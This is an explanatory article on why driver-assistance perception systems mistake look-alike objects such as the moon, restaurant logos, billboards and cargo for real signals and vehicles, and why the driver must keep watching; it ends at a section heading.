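# Why driver-assistance systems mistake look-alike road objects, and why the driver must keep watching

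## How these systems see the road, and what is left to the driver

A driver-assistance system steers a car and controls its speed while the driver stays responsible for watching the road. Engineers and regulators also call this partial automation, or Level 2 on SAE International's scale. Tesla, Ford, General Motors and most Chinese carmakers sell such systems. Each depends on a perception system, the sensors and software that turn camera images and other signals into a description of the road, such as a car 40 metres ahead, a red light, or a lane bending left. Neural networks do most of this processing. They learn from large collections of labelled images, and they make mistakes that few human drivers would make, particularly with look-alikes, objects whose images resemble those of a different class the network has learned.

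Many of these mistakes only jolt the driver, but others have killed people. The first fatal crash of a car with driving automation engaged happened in 2016 in Williston, Florida. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has examined many such crashes since, and its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* describes partial automation as having "considerable limitations in detecting hazards". Carmakers rely on the driver to notice and correct the system's errors. How well he can do so depends a good deal on the kind of error and how many seconds it leaves him. Understanding both requires knowing how the system turns an image into a decision to brake.

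### From pixels to the brake

As a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h), its forward camera captures dozens of images a second. To the computer, each image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

An object detector is a neural network that draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a label and a confidence score. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on this scene, mostly in simulation, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. All five were trained on MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked 80 kinds of object, and they can only assign these 80 labels. COCO includes "stop sign" and "traffic light" but not "picture of a stop sign" or "red shop sign", so a detector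 gives a red disc on a shop front either the nearest available label or none.

A segmentation model labels every pixel as road, car, sky or another category instead of drawing boxes around objects. This suits things that have no neat outline, above all the stretch of asphalt the car may drive on. But when an object and its background have nearly the same colour, the model can confuse the two and, for example, label the pale side of a vehicle as sky.

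The confidence score is a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the calculation behind it to give high scores to the stop signs in the training images and low scores to everything else in them, so the score may not match the probability that the label is right. Only testing can show whether 90 of every 100 boxes with a score of 0.9 contain a stop sign, and the result can change with the weather, the camera or the country. On an image unlike anything in the training data, a wrong label can get a high score.

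The software then discards boxes that score below a threshold and passes the rest on. Vassilev and colleagues used two thresholds. They set any score below 0.20 from a single detector to zero, then averaged the five detectors' scores and required a mean of at least 0.75. The second threshold is quite strict. If four detectors give a sign 0.90 and the fifth gives it 0.15, which counts as zero, the mean is 0.72 and the sign is rejected. The team chose 0.75 to limit false alarms, and they caution that it fits their scenario and is not a general safety benchmark.

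The system can make two kinds of error. In a false detection, it reports an object that is not there or mislabels one that is, and the car may brake for nothing ("phantom braking"). In a missed detection, it fails to report a real object or discards it, and the car drives on. Raising the confidence threshold reduces false detections but increases missed ones, and lowering it does the reverse. If a detector gives a confidence score of 0.55 to a stop sign behind a bush and 0.60 to a red advertisement, no threshold can keep the sign and drop the advertisement. Only a better network or another source of information can separate them. It is also not obvious that a maker should always prefer false detections to missed ones. A car that brakes hard on an open motorway risks being hit from behind, and a driver who has sat through enough needless stops may switch the system off or learn to override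 it.

A single frame is weak evidence, so the software tracks each object over several. It matches a box in one frame with a box in the next by position, size and expected motion, and it commonly lets the car act only on objects that persist. Tracking filters out brief false detections, such as a reflection that resembles a pedestrian for a thirtieth of a second, but it helps little against a look-alike that stands beside the road and looks the same in every frame. The software can also lose a real object after the car has begun to respond. Vassilev and colleagues therefore require the mean score, once it has passed 0.75, to stay above that value as the car comes closer, because a sudden fall could cause the planning software to stop braking partway through the manoeuvre.

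The car also needs to know how far away the sign is, and a single camera does not measure that. For an object of known size the geometry is simple:

distance = focal length × real width ÷ width in the image

with the focal length and the width in the image both in pixels. A common American stop sign is 0.76 metres wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, which is plausible for a forward camera, a sign that fills 30 pixels is about 25 metres away. But a sign half as wide at half the distance fills the same 30 pixels. Networks draw on further cues, such as the point where an object meets the road and the way it grows from frame to frame, though the result remains an inference.

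Finally the planning software compares the distance with what the car needs in order to stop. Vassilev and colleagues use a standard approximation for a comfortable stop, in metres:

stopping distance = (s × r) ÷ 3.6 + s² ÷ (250 × μ)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and μ the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph, with one second to react, this gives 25.84 metres on dry asphalt (μ = 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet (μ = 0.25). So on a dry road the detector has to be sure of the sign by the time it is some 30 pixels wide, and on a wet road at about half that. At 70 mph the same formula gives roughly 99 metres on dry asphalt, and each further second of delay, whether the software or the driver causes it, adds another 31.

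Across 972 simulated scenarios, and 1,056 more with harsher weather and more obstructions, fog and poor light lowered the detectors' scores the most. Objects in front of the sign delayed its recognition, and the scores were less reliable when the sign was farther away. The experiment used freely available detectors, not any carmaker's own software, and included only a few drives with a real vehicle, though their results were consistent with the simulations. So it is better evidence of how perception degrades than of how often any car on sale gets a sign wrong.

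Some carmakers now use an end-to-end network instead of separate programs for these stages. This single network is trained to turn camera images into driving commands, and it need not produce any intermediate label or score that an engineer could inspect.

### What camera, radar and lidar measure

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction, so it is the only common sensor that can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echo's delay to measure an object's distance, and the shift in the echo's frequency to measure how fast the object is approaching or receding. It works in the dark and copes well with fog, but it captures little detail. Ordinary car radar is poor at judging height, so a stopped lorry in the lane and a metal gantry above the road can return similar echoes. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times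 their return from each direction to build a three-dimensional cloud of points.

Lidar is the sensor that most directly distinguishes a flat picture from a solid object. A man painted on the back of a van returns a flat sheet of points, and an image of a man projected onto the road returns only the road surface. Radar also helps with the projection, which produces no echo, but a metal billboard produces the same echo whatever is printed on it. A single camera frame cannot show whether something is flat or solid, because the right picture at the right size yields the same pixels as the object. A second camera or a series of frames can, in principle, because the near parts of a solid scene shift relative to the far parts as the viewpoint changes, while a picture moves as one piece. However, this shift shrinks with distance, and the system has to classify the object while the car is still far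 away. Even perfect depth measurement would help little with traffic signs, because a genuine stop sign is also a flat printed panel, and only its size, position and surroundings distinguish it from a copy.

Many makers combine sensors so that one can compensate for the weaknesses of another, which engineers call sensor fusion. This helps but does not solve the problem. According to Vassilev and colleagues, glare and fog degrade cameras, and water droplets in heavy rain interfere with lidar. The threshold problem also remains in a new form, because the software needs a rule for when the camera data indicate an obstacle and the radar data do not. Tesla has moved away from combining sensors. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), refers to the company's transition to a "vision-only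 system" in 2021.

### Who watches the road

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels. The roles below follow the chart in NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver, with continuous help in either steering or speed | Driver |
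| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Driver, with continuous help in both steering and speed | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System, until it asks the driver to take over | System |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System, within a limited area or set of conditions | System |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System, on all roads | System |

The names are a little confusing because SAE reserves "driver assistance" for Level 1, while the systems commonly called driver assistance today are Level 2. A level also applies to the feature in use, not the whole car, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip.

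The important boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3, and it concerns what SAE calls "object and event detection and response". NHTSA's letter defines this as detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, preparing a response, and carrying it out. At Level 2 the system does part of this, such as finding the car ahead and slowing down behind it. The driver does the rest, which nobody can list in full because it includes whatever the system gets wrong. According to a table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver at Level 1 must supervise the system, intervene as necessary, and immediately take over the whole task when required. At Level 2 the system takes over another control, but the driver still has all of those duties.

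Watching for the system's errors is harder than it sounds, because the system cannot warn the driver of an object it has not detected. The car holds its speed, no alarm sounds, and the driver can notice the object only by watching the road. The driver can feel a false detection, but only once the car is already braking.

At Level 3 the car takes over the duty of watching the road. The driver may stop watching but must be available to take over, and the system must recognise when it is about to reach its limits. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a feature for slow, dense motorway traffic, which alerts the driver in time when the traffic clears or a snowstorm begins. A Level 4 system has to manage without the driver. If something goes wrong, it brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. Systems at both levels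 can still make perception errors, but a Level 3 or 4 design that depended on the human to catch a missed lorry would be defective by definition, whereas a Level 2 design does depend on the driver to catch such errors.

The levels describe who ought to do what. SAE International states that a driver who fails to monitor the road still has the role of driver. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay in a newsletter on automated vehicles, is pessimistic about whether people can fill that role. It argues that by the time a capable system runs a stop sign, the driver supervising it will long since have stopped paying attention to stop signs, and that a drive can go from uneventful to fatal within "a handful or two" of seconds. On this view, reacting instantly to such rare errors would take superhuman ability. The essay is describing overreliance, in which the driver comes to trust the system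 and stops checking it. Carmakers try to counter this with driver monitoring, which senses the driver's hands, head or eyes. The essay's argument is plausible, and it implies that a system that errs less often gives its driver less practice in catching errors. Only crashes and experiments can show how much this cancels the benefit of fewer errors.

Automatic emergency braking is a different function from driver assistance, although it may use the same camera. It brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent, whether the driver or the driver-assistance system is driving. SAE International excludes it from the levels of driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment and does not take over any of the driver's work. It will sometimes catch what the driver-assistance system misses, but two functions that rely on the same sensors can miss the same object, and they may not both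 be switched on. The NTSB has asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines under which partial automation and emergency braking would operate together.

### The systems on sale in 2026

No car on sale to the American public drives itself. NHTSA tells consumers that even the highest level of automation they can buy requires the driver's undivided attention.

Tesla offers the best-known systems. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also makes turns, obeys traffic lights and drives on city streets. The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026) reports that NHTSA classes it as a partial automation system despite its name, and that Tesla has agreed to call it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Tesla counted 1.48 million active subscriptions at the end of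 June 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026), citing the company's quarterly figures, reports that there were about 1.75 million by the end of September and that more than 75 percent of new Teslas in North America came with a subscription.

Ford's BlueCruise and GM's Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways, but drivers must still watch the road. On those highways, BlueCruise steers, brakes and accelerates, and monitors whether the driver is paying attention, according to an Associated Press story on WTOP. GM (2026) reported in April 2026 that nearly 750,000 vehicles, across 23 models, had Super Cruise, and that its customers had driven one billion miles hands-free. They drove nearly half of those miles in the previous twelve months, over 7.1 million hours, which works out to an average of about 70 miles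 per hour. At that speed, a car needs about 99 metres to stop. GM plans to offer "eyes-off" driving in 2028, but for now it tells drivers, in a footnote to the same announcement, always to pay attention.

The technology has spread furthest in China. In 2026, 70 percent of new passenger cars there have combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2, and over 30 percent have the more capable kind that follows a navigation route, according to ministry figures in Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The ministry's figure for the first seven months of 2025 was 62.58 percent, according to People's Daily's *Shift in intelligent EVs enthuses consumers*. Large suppliers include Huawei, with Qiankun ADS, and the carmaker BYD, whose God's Eye system now comes in cars that cost about 70,000 yuan (about 10,000 dollars).

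## The moon, a restaurant logo and a truck carrying traffic lights

In April 2020 Tesla began releasing Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, a test feature that lets a car with driver assistance slow down and stop at junctions. With the feature on, falsely detecting a light or sign could make the car brake. Over the next fifteen months owners filmed several such mistakes, three of which became well known. The software has changed a great deal since, so the clips are not a guide to what a Tesla does today, but they are still useful because viewers can see what the car got wrong.

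### What the owners filmed

In the earliest of the three cases, a Tesla driver came over a hill on a 40 mph road and filmed his car starting to slow for a Burger King's roadside sign. Mashed's *How A Smart Car Glitch Led To A Burger King Whopper Promotion* quotes him as saying, "it thinks the Burger King sign is a stop sign, over and over again." The car then carried on, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021). An AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign*, reports that the car stopped, but Business Insider's description of the footage is probably more reliable.

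Burger King made the clip into a 47-second advertisement in June 2020 and offered a free Whopper to drivers who could show their car making the same mistake. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs* reported that several Tesla owners posted pictures, but none reproduced the error. The campaign ran for only a day, so this is weak evidence of how common the error was. Business Insider reports that Tesla fixed the error in a later update.

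In June 2021 a Model 3 was following a truck at about 80 mph when a stream of traffic lights appeared on its screen. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun* compares the effect to a rhythm game, with lights flying out of the back of the truck and over the car. The owner later posted a second clip showing that the truck was carrying three real traffic lights. They were switched off, and the car never seemed to brake for them, according to Futurism's *Watch Tesla Autopilot Get Bamboozled by a Truck Hauling Traffic Lights* (2021).

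The lack of braking is a little surprising because, according to Tesla's manual page for the feature, *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, the car slows for every traffic light it detects, including lights that are green or off. Teslascope's *Release Notes* shows similar wording for the 2020 update. Perhaps the feature was not active. The accounts disagree on which system was driving: Jalopnik and Futurism call it Autopilot, while AI Incident Database's *Tesla FSD Misidentified Truck Hauling Traffic Lights as Trail of Traffic Lights* attributes the error to Full Self-Driving (FSD). Or the software may have classified the lights as not applying to the car's lane. According to Tesla's manual page, the display shows such lights as faded and the car does not slow for them.

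In July 2021, an owner named Jordan Nelson posted a video in which his car repeatedly displayed a yellow traffic light while an unusually yellow moon hung over the road. Udayavani's *Tesla's Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021) counted 13 lights, each of which appeared on the screen, came closer and passed before the next. A second owner replied with a video of the same mistake, so the problem was not limited to one car. Nelson also wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down", in a post that Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* reproduces. The evidence for the slowing is weaker than for the false lights, and AI Incident Database's *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light* records it only as alleged.

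A Tesla's display can show a false detection without the car reacting to it. In *Tesla Autopilot/FSD Quirk*, a post on the forum Tesla Motors Club, an owner describes a low, slightly orange sun that made one yellow traffic light after another appear on his display. The car drove normally, but he was using only adaptive cruise control and did not have the Full Self-Driving option. The same false detection could cause a Tesla with that option to brake.

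Other owners reported that their cars mistook the sun for a red light or, in October 2020, red lettering on a petrol-station flag for a stop light (Schrader, *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*). The clips show that these errors happened but not how often, because people rarely upload videos of drives without errors.

### Why the moon gets a label

Outsiders cannot inspect the networks in these cars, so any explanation of these errors is partly inference. Still, the errors are unsurprising given how image classifiers generally work. As Gizmodo Australia explained in its article on the Burger King campaign, sign-recognition systems match signs to a set of criteria by probability rather than reading them.

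For each label on its fixed list, a classifier computes a raw score from the image, and a function called softmax commonly turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of a label = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose the list contains only "traffic light", "stop sign" and "car", and an image of the moon gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 1. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ about 2.7, the share for "traffic light" is 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 0.91. None of the labels fits, yet the result looks like near certainty. Raw scores of −6, −9 and −9 would also give 0.91, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The share measures how much better "traffic light" fits than the other labels on the list, so it can be high even when "traffic light" fits poorly.

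Detectors usually have some way to report no object. One method adds a "background" label. If the moon gets a background score of 4 as well, the share for "traffic light" drops to 0.48, and a threshold of 0.75 would reject that label. Another method scores each label separately, so all the scores can be low at once. But the network has to learn from examples what counts as background. If the training images contain thousands of trees, walls and street lamps but almost no low yellow moons, training doesn't ensure that the moon will get a high background score. Other research tries to compute scores that flag unknown objects.

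The scores depend on training, which adjusts the network to reduce its average error over the labelled images. The network can learn any cue that separates the classes in those images, even if a person wouldn't consider it the defining one. Researchers call this shortcut learning. An invented set of 10,000 images of something red and roundish on a pole might contain 9,990 stop signs and 10 shop signs. A network that relies on colour and rough outline alone would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Learning to check the lettering as well would remove at most ten errors, so training does little to encourage this.

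To a person, the Burger King sign looks little like a stop sign, which is an octagon with white letters. But much of the difference is hard to see at the distance where a car has to start braking. The stopping formula that Vassilev and colleagues use gives about 40 metres for a comfortable stop from 40 mph on dry asphalt. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.76 metres wide fills 19 pixels at that range, and the corners of the octagon project less than one pixel beyond a circle drawn inside it. The letters in STOP are only a few pixels wide. Colour and rough outline are still visible at long range, so a network trained to find signs early will probably rely on them.

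A driver-assistance system may mistake the moon for a yellow traffic light for a similar reason. By day, a traffic light's dark housing and column of three lenses are visible. At night, the housing may blend into the background, leaving only a small glowing disc above the road. Most such yellow discs in a collection of driving images will be traffic lights or lamps.

The truck is a different case because the software correctly labelled the objects on it as traffic lights. It lacked the information that they were cargo, and no refinement of softmax or of colour and shape would supply that. The stream of lights on the display suggests that the software treated every traffic light as fixed to the ground. It would then place a light at one point on the road and, after the car had passed that point, detect the same light still ahead, apparently at a new place.

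Tesla can correct any one error by collecting more data. For example, it can gather images of Burger King signs, mark them as background and retrain the network. Electrek mentions a talk in which Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained how the company used data collection to improve its detection of stop signs. Max Little, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham and MIT whom Futurism quotes, took the truck as a sign that recording more data would probably never be enough for full autonomy. Jalopnik made the narrower point, about the same clip, that Tesla could treat this truck as a special case, but that fix would work only until a truck with a different arrangement of traffic lights came along. The narrower point seems safer. Each correction removes a known look-alike and may well cover similar ones, but it doesn't show how many others remain.

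### What would have caught the three errors

The moon is about 0.52 degrees wide in the sky. A traffic-light lens 30 centimetres across has the same apparent width at a distance of about 33 metres, and in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, both are about 9 pixels wide. The car's motion can distinguish them. At 25 metres per second (56 mph), a real lens would be 8 metres away and about 37 pixels wide one second later, while the moon would still be about 9 pixels wide.

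The same arithmetic may explain the 13 lights on Nelson's screen. Software that assumes a lens of normal size would place the moon 33 metres ahead. At 25 metres per second, the car would pass that point after 1.3 seconds. Because the moon would still be in the image, the software would place another light 33 metres further on. Some independent evidence suggests that Teslas have used size in this way. The Drive quotes a man named Qazi, who found that a Tesla tried to stop slightly too early at unusually large stop signs and concluded that it relied partly on the sign's size. Tesla did not confirm this.

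A second of driving may be enough to tell the moon from a traffic light, but the software has to finish that check well before a real light is 33 metres away, which is already too close for a comfortable stop. From 25 metres per second, a comfortable stop on dry asphalt takes about 68 metres, and at that range the lens is only 4.4 pixels wide. To finish a one-second check by then, the software has to start 93 metres away, where the lens is 3.2 pixels wide. It must therefore detect growth of little more than one pixel in a bright object with blurred edges, from a car that is pitching on its suspension. Waiting for a clearer result means braking harder for every real light.

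The rate at which its image grows would also distinguish the restaurant sign from a stop sign, if the restaurant sign is much larger. A restaurant sign 3 metres wide and 100 metres away, for example, would span 30 pixels, about the same as a stop sign at 25 metres. After one second at 40 mph, the stop sign would span 107 pixels and the restaurant sign only 37. Perhaps a difference like this led the car to drop the false detection and drive on, although a sharper view of the logo would have had the same effect. The image of the truck's lights would not grow at all while the truck stayed the same distance ahead.

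Designers have at least three other checks to choose from, and each would have helped with some of these errors.

| Check | Low moon | Restaurant sign | Lights on the truck | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth as the car approaches | Catches it in about a second | Catches it if the sign is large | Catches them while the gap is steady | Later braking for real signals; unreliable at long range |
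| Height above the road | Misses it at first | Uncertain, especially on a hill | Probably catches them | May reject low or temporary signals |
| Map of known signals | Catches it away from junctions | Catches it if the map is right | Catches them on a motorway | May reject signals missing from the map |
| Context, such as traffic ahead | Catches it if other cars drive on | Catches it if other cars drive on | Catches them if the software links them to the truck | Needs other traffic, or a model of how objects relate |

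Checking an object's height does not always rule out the moon. If a signal hangs 5 metres above the road and the camera sits at 1.4 metres, the signal appears about 6 degrees above the horizontal from 33 metres away, and so could the moon. At that distance, a signal at 30 degrees would have to be 19 metres above the camera, so the software could safely reject a moon that high. Udayavani describes Nelson's moon as high in the sky, but Business Insider and Jalopnik both call it low, which would explain why a height check might have failed. Hills complicate the calculation because they tilt the camera relative to the road ahead, and the Burger King sign came into view just as the car came over one.

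Map data could help a car reject false traffic lights on a motorway, where there are no real ones. But a car that strictly followed the map would miss any light or stop sign the map lacked. Tesla uses map data in this feature, but its manual warns that even the most recent maps do not contain every light and stop sign, so the system relies heavily on the cameras. Temporary signals at roadworks are especially difficult because they are absent from the map and often mounted low. A car that ignored signals for either reason could drive through one.

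Business Insider says it is arguably safer for a Tesla to recognise too many lights and signs than too few. That is surely right for a stop sign at a crossroads, but it is less clear on a motorway, where there is almost never a real signal to miss. A good design would probably set the balance differently for the two roads, but it would then depend on the map, which has gaps.

### Rules that use the behaviour of other cars

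A human driver who is unsure about a signal often looks at what other drivers are doing. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas at Dallas describe a computer program based on this habit. In one of their examples, which is similar to the Burger King case, a group of cars ahead doesn't stop at what looks like a stop sign, so the sign is probably something else.

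The system adds a layer of written rules to a set of neural networks. The networks turn images from six cameras into a view from above, determine whether a red light applies to the car, and label what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as turning left or changing lanes. A clustering program then looks for groups of at least two vehicles that do the same thing in nearly the same place within 20 seconds. The system applies its rules to these groups. If a vehicle has stopped in front at a junction, or a stream of vehicles is crossing the car's path, the system concludes that the light is red. If several vehicles change lanes at the same spot with no junction nearby, it concludes that something is probably blocking the road. When the rules and the traffic-light network give different results, the system uses the result from the rules.

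Kimbrell and colleagues tested the idea in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with up to 200 other vehicles and some bad weather. The rules were always active in half of the tests. In the other half, the system applied them only when a measure of the network's uncertainty passed a threshold, which saves computing time. For the red lights in that half, the team also added noise to raise the network's uncertainty.

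| Test | Recordings | Accuracy of the networks alone | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights, rules always active | 8 | 24–76% | 41–85% |
| Stopped vehicle in the road, rules always active | 4 | 23–93% | 100% |
| Red lights, rules active when uncertain | 4 | 61–79% | 83–96% |
| Animals in the road, rules active when uncertain | 2 | 93–94% | 95–96% |

The rules improved accuracy in every recording, by 5 to 56 percentage points in the first test. But the network's accuracy without them was very low. In one recording it recognised only about 5 percent of the red lights, and a carmaker would never release such a network. Improving a detector that misses almost everything is much easier than improving one that is wrong once in several thousand junctions, and the experiment does not show what the rules would add to the more accurate detector.

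The perfect score for stopped vehicles calls for even more caution. Every frame in those recordings contained an obstruction, and the other cars always changed lanes to avoid it. A program that reported an obstacle in every frame, regardless of its input, would also have scored 100 percent. The test shows that the rule detects real obstructions, but it doesn't measure how often the rule would give a false alarm on a clear road, where cars also change lanes in groups for other reasons, such as passing a slow lorry.

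Accuracy is a misleading measure in the animal test because few frames contained an animal. The network, which had never seen animals in training, detected none of them and still scored 93 or 94 percent. With the rules, the system found 29 percent of the animals in one town and 33 percent in the other, but it missed about two thirds of them.

Most of these corrections concern objects the network had missed, whereas the three Tesla errors were false detections. The principle should work for both kinds of error, and precision, the share of reported red lights that were really red, also rose in all eight recordings of the first test. But the test objects included no look-alikes, and stop signs appear only as an illustration. The method also needs other cars to observe, and there are none on an empty road at night, where a low moon is most conspicuous. If the cars ahead run the same software,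 they may brake for the same moon, and then their behaviour is no longer independent evidence.

Tesla already uses a simple version of the idea. According to its manual, a car approaching a green light normally waits for the driver's permission to continue, but it may continue without it if the car in front goes through and the driver's hands are on the wheel. Kimbrell and colleagues claim their results prove that a system based on this idea can reach 100 percent accuracy and full automation. Simulations with a weak network and a handful of hand-written rules do not come close to proving that, but they do make a decent case for checking a detector's output against the traffic around it.

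### Comparable reports from 2026

Owners and journalists have continued to report similar errors. The clearest report is from August 2026, when *特斯拉FSD误判救护车，绿灯急刹车致物品飞脱* (星辰失控者, 2026), a video post on the Chinese portal Sina, relayed an American owner's complaint. His car was running FSD version 14.3.5 at more than 80 km/h and had a green light when it braked so hard that a bag and his lunch flew off the passenger seat. After watching the footage, he blamed an ambulance that was approaching the junction without warning lights or siren. If he is right, the error resembles the one with the truck more than the one with the moon, because the ambulance was real but was not on an emergency call, so the car had no need to give way. The explanation is the owner's own, and he has no access to what the network computed.

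Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, reported in November on a study in which the system misidentified road signs. This is the closest recent parallel to the Burger King error, and because it comes from a study, it is better evidence than a viral clip. Electrek (2026) described a more alarming video in February, in which FSD tried to drive its owner into a lake. The system may have mistaken water for road, or there may have been a fault in the route or the planning, but it is impossible to tell which from a video of the car's path.

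There is also evidence of improvement. OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in nearly 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after complaints dropped sharply following software updates. The summary mentions no crashes or injuries. Look-alikes are only one possible reason for braking without an apparent cause, so the drop in complaints does not show that the cars have stopped mistaking them for real road objects. NHTSA remains interested in Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, the feature behind the 2020 and 2021 clips, and expressly included it in the system under examination in a request for information about FSD.

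### What the makers tell the driver

Carmakers acknowledge this weakness. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* warns that the system may display signs that do not exist when there are "things that look similar in color or shape to recognized objects", such as similar signs, electric signs, signboards and structures. An older Honda manual on ManualsLib adds a lorry with a speed-limit sticker on its back. The system recognises the sticker correctly but, like the traffic lights on the truck, the sticker does not apply to the road.

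Honda's function mainly informs the driver. Honda's *About Traffic Sign Recognition System* explains that it shows recognised signs on the instrument panel and makes a speed-limit icon blink if the car is going too fast. A false sign there only briefly confuses the driver. Honda still tells drivers not to rely too much on the system, and states in its general warning about assistance functions that overreliance may lead to collisions and death.

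In a Tesla, the same sort of error can make the car brake. Tesla's manual page says the feature "may inaccurately detect a traffic light or stop sign", causing the car to slow unexpectedly, and tells the driver to be prepared to act at all times. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* says adaptive cruise control may also react to vehicles or objects that do not exist or are not in the car's lane. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, which covers the newer system, gives broader warnings, including debris, construction zones and cargo protruding from vehicles, but does not mention look-alikes. It says the list covers only a fraction of the situations in which the car may behave unexpectedly.

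These warnings give the plainest reason for keeping a driver in charge, which is that he can recognise the moon when the software may not. It is less clear that they help him do the job. Tesla tells drivers never to try to predict where the traffic-light feature will stop or continue, because its behaviour may seem inconsistent. A driver therefore cannot learn a short list of trouble spots and relax elsewhere. He has to judge every signal himself, as he would without the feature, and then compare his judgement with what the car is about to do.

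The older feature at least makes that comparison easier. Before the car stops, the display shows the signal the car has detected and a red line where it will halt, so an attentive driver can notice a false detection early. If the car has detected a green or unlit light, the driver can briefly press the accelerator to continue. According to Tesla's manual page, the car ignores this press for a stop sign until it has come to a halt, because the designers did not want it to roll through. That is sensible at a real stop sign, but if the car mistakes a restaurant sign for one on a 40 mph road, the driver has to take over while the cars behind are closing in.

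## Billboards and projected images

A photograph of a stop sign shows the octagon, the white border and the letters, so a network that labels it "stop sign" has identified the pictured object correctly. The mistake is treating the picture as a real roadside sign that applies to traffic. This differs from the error with the restaurant logo, which the network mislabeled, probably because of shortcut learning. A sharper camera would not help here, because a sharper image of a good photograph only looks more like the real sign.

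### Advertisements that stopped cars

In April 2021 Andy Weedman noticed that his Tesla Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives he spotted a billboard, which Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes as a reminder to stop for school buses, showing a stop sign next to an image of a police officer about 20 feet tall. Weedman then filmed the car slowing from 35 mph to a full stop in the middle of the road with Autopilot on, according to Futurism. This is better evidence than most viral clips because the same picture produced the same error on several drives.

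Tesla could train its network to ignore signs on billboards, but Jalopnik points out that the car might then ignore a real stop sign with a billboard behind it. As the car moves, a real sign shifts against the billboard in the camera image, while a printed one does not. This difference can distinguish the two if the gap between the real sign and the billboard is large enough. Suppose a real sign stands 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, with a billboard 20 metres behind it. After the car drives 10 metres, the sign shifts against the billboard by about 7 pixels in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the billboard is only 2 metres behind the sign, the shift is about 1 pixel, which is hard to measure from a moving car.

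Three years later, a Li Auto L9, a large Chinese SUV, braked from 77 km/h to a stop on the G70 Expressway for vans pictured on a billboard, and another car hit it from behind, according to Carscoops' *Chinese SUV Duped By Billboard Brakes For Fake Crash, Causes Real Accident*. A Chinese newspaper article, 海峡都市报's *误把广告牌当真车 高速紧急刹车致后车追尾* (2024), reports that the L9's driver had slight injuries to his hand and face and was using driver assistance. Carscoops instead attributes the stop to automatic emergency braking. Both may be right, since emergency braking can intervene while driver assistance is on.

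Wu (2024) reported in *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China's Li Auto Says* that Li Auto found the system had mistaken the image for a real vehicle parked ahead. The traffic police still held the L9's owner fully responsible. He demanded 20,000 yuan (about 2,750 dollars) from Li Auto, which offered 4,000 yuan.

He probably could have done little in time. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard but realistic on a dry road, stops a car from 77 km/h in 2.7 seconds. If the driver needs one second to realise that the road is clear and override the brakes, the car has already slowed by 29 km/h. If both cars brake equally hard, the driver behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance he covers while reacting, which at 77 km/h is 21 metres for a one-second reaction and 32 metres for a second and a half.

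Other cars, including some from other makers, have made the same error. In May 2023 a Li Auto L7 made an emergency stop for a billboard picture of the sprinter Su Bingtian. Wu adds that cars from Xpeng, Nio, Aito and Tesla have had similar accidents. An engineer quoted in 海峡都市报 says such false detections are quite common in driver assistance.

### Lidar and the Li Auto crash

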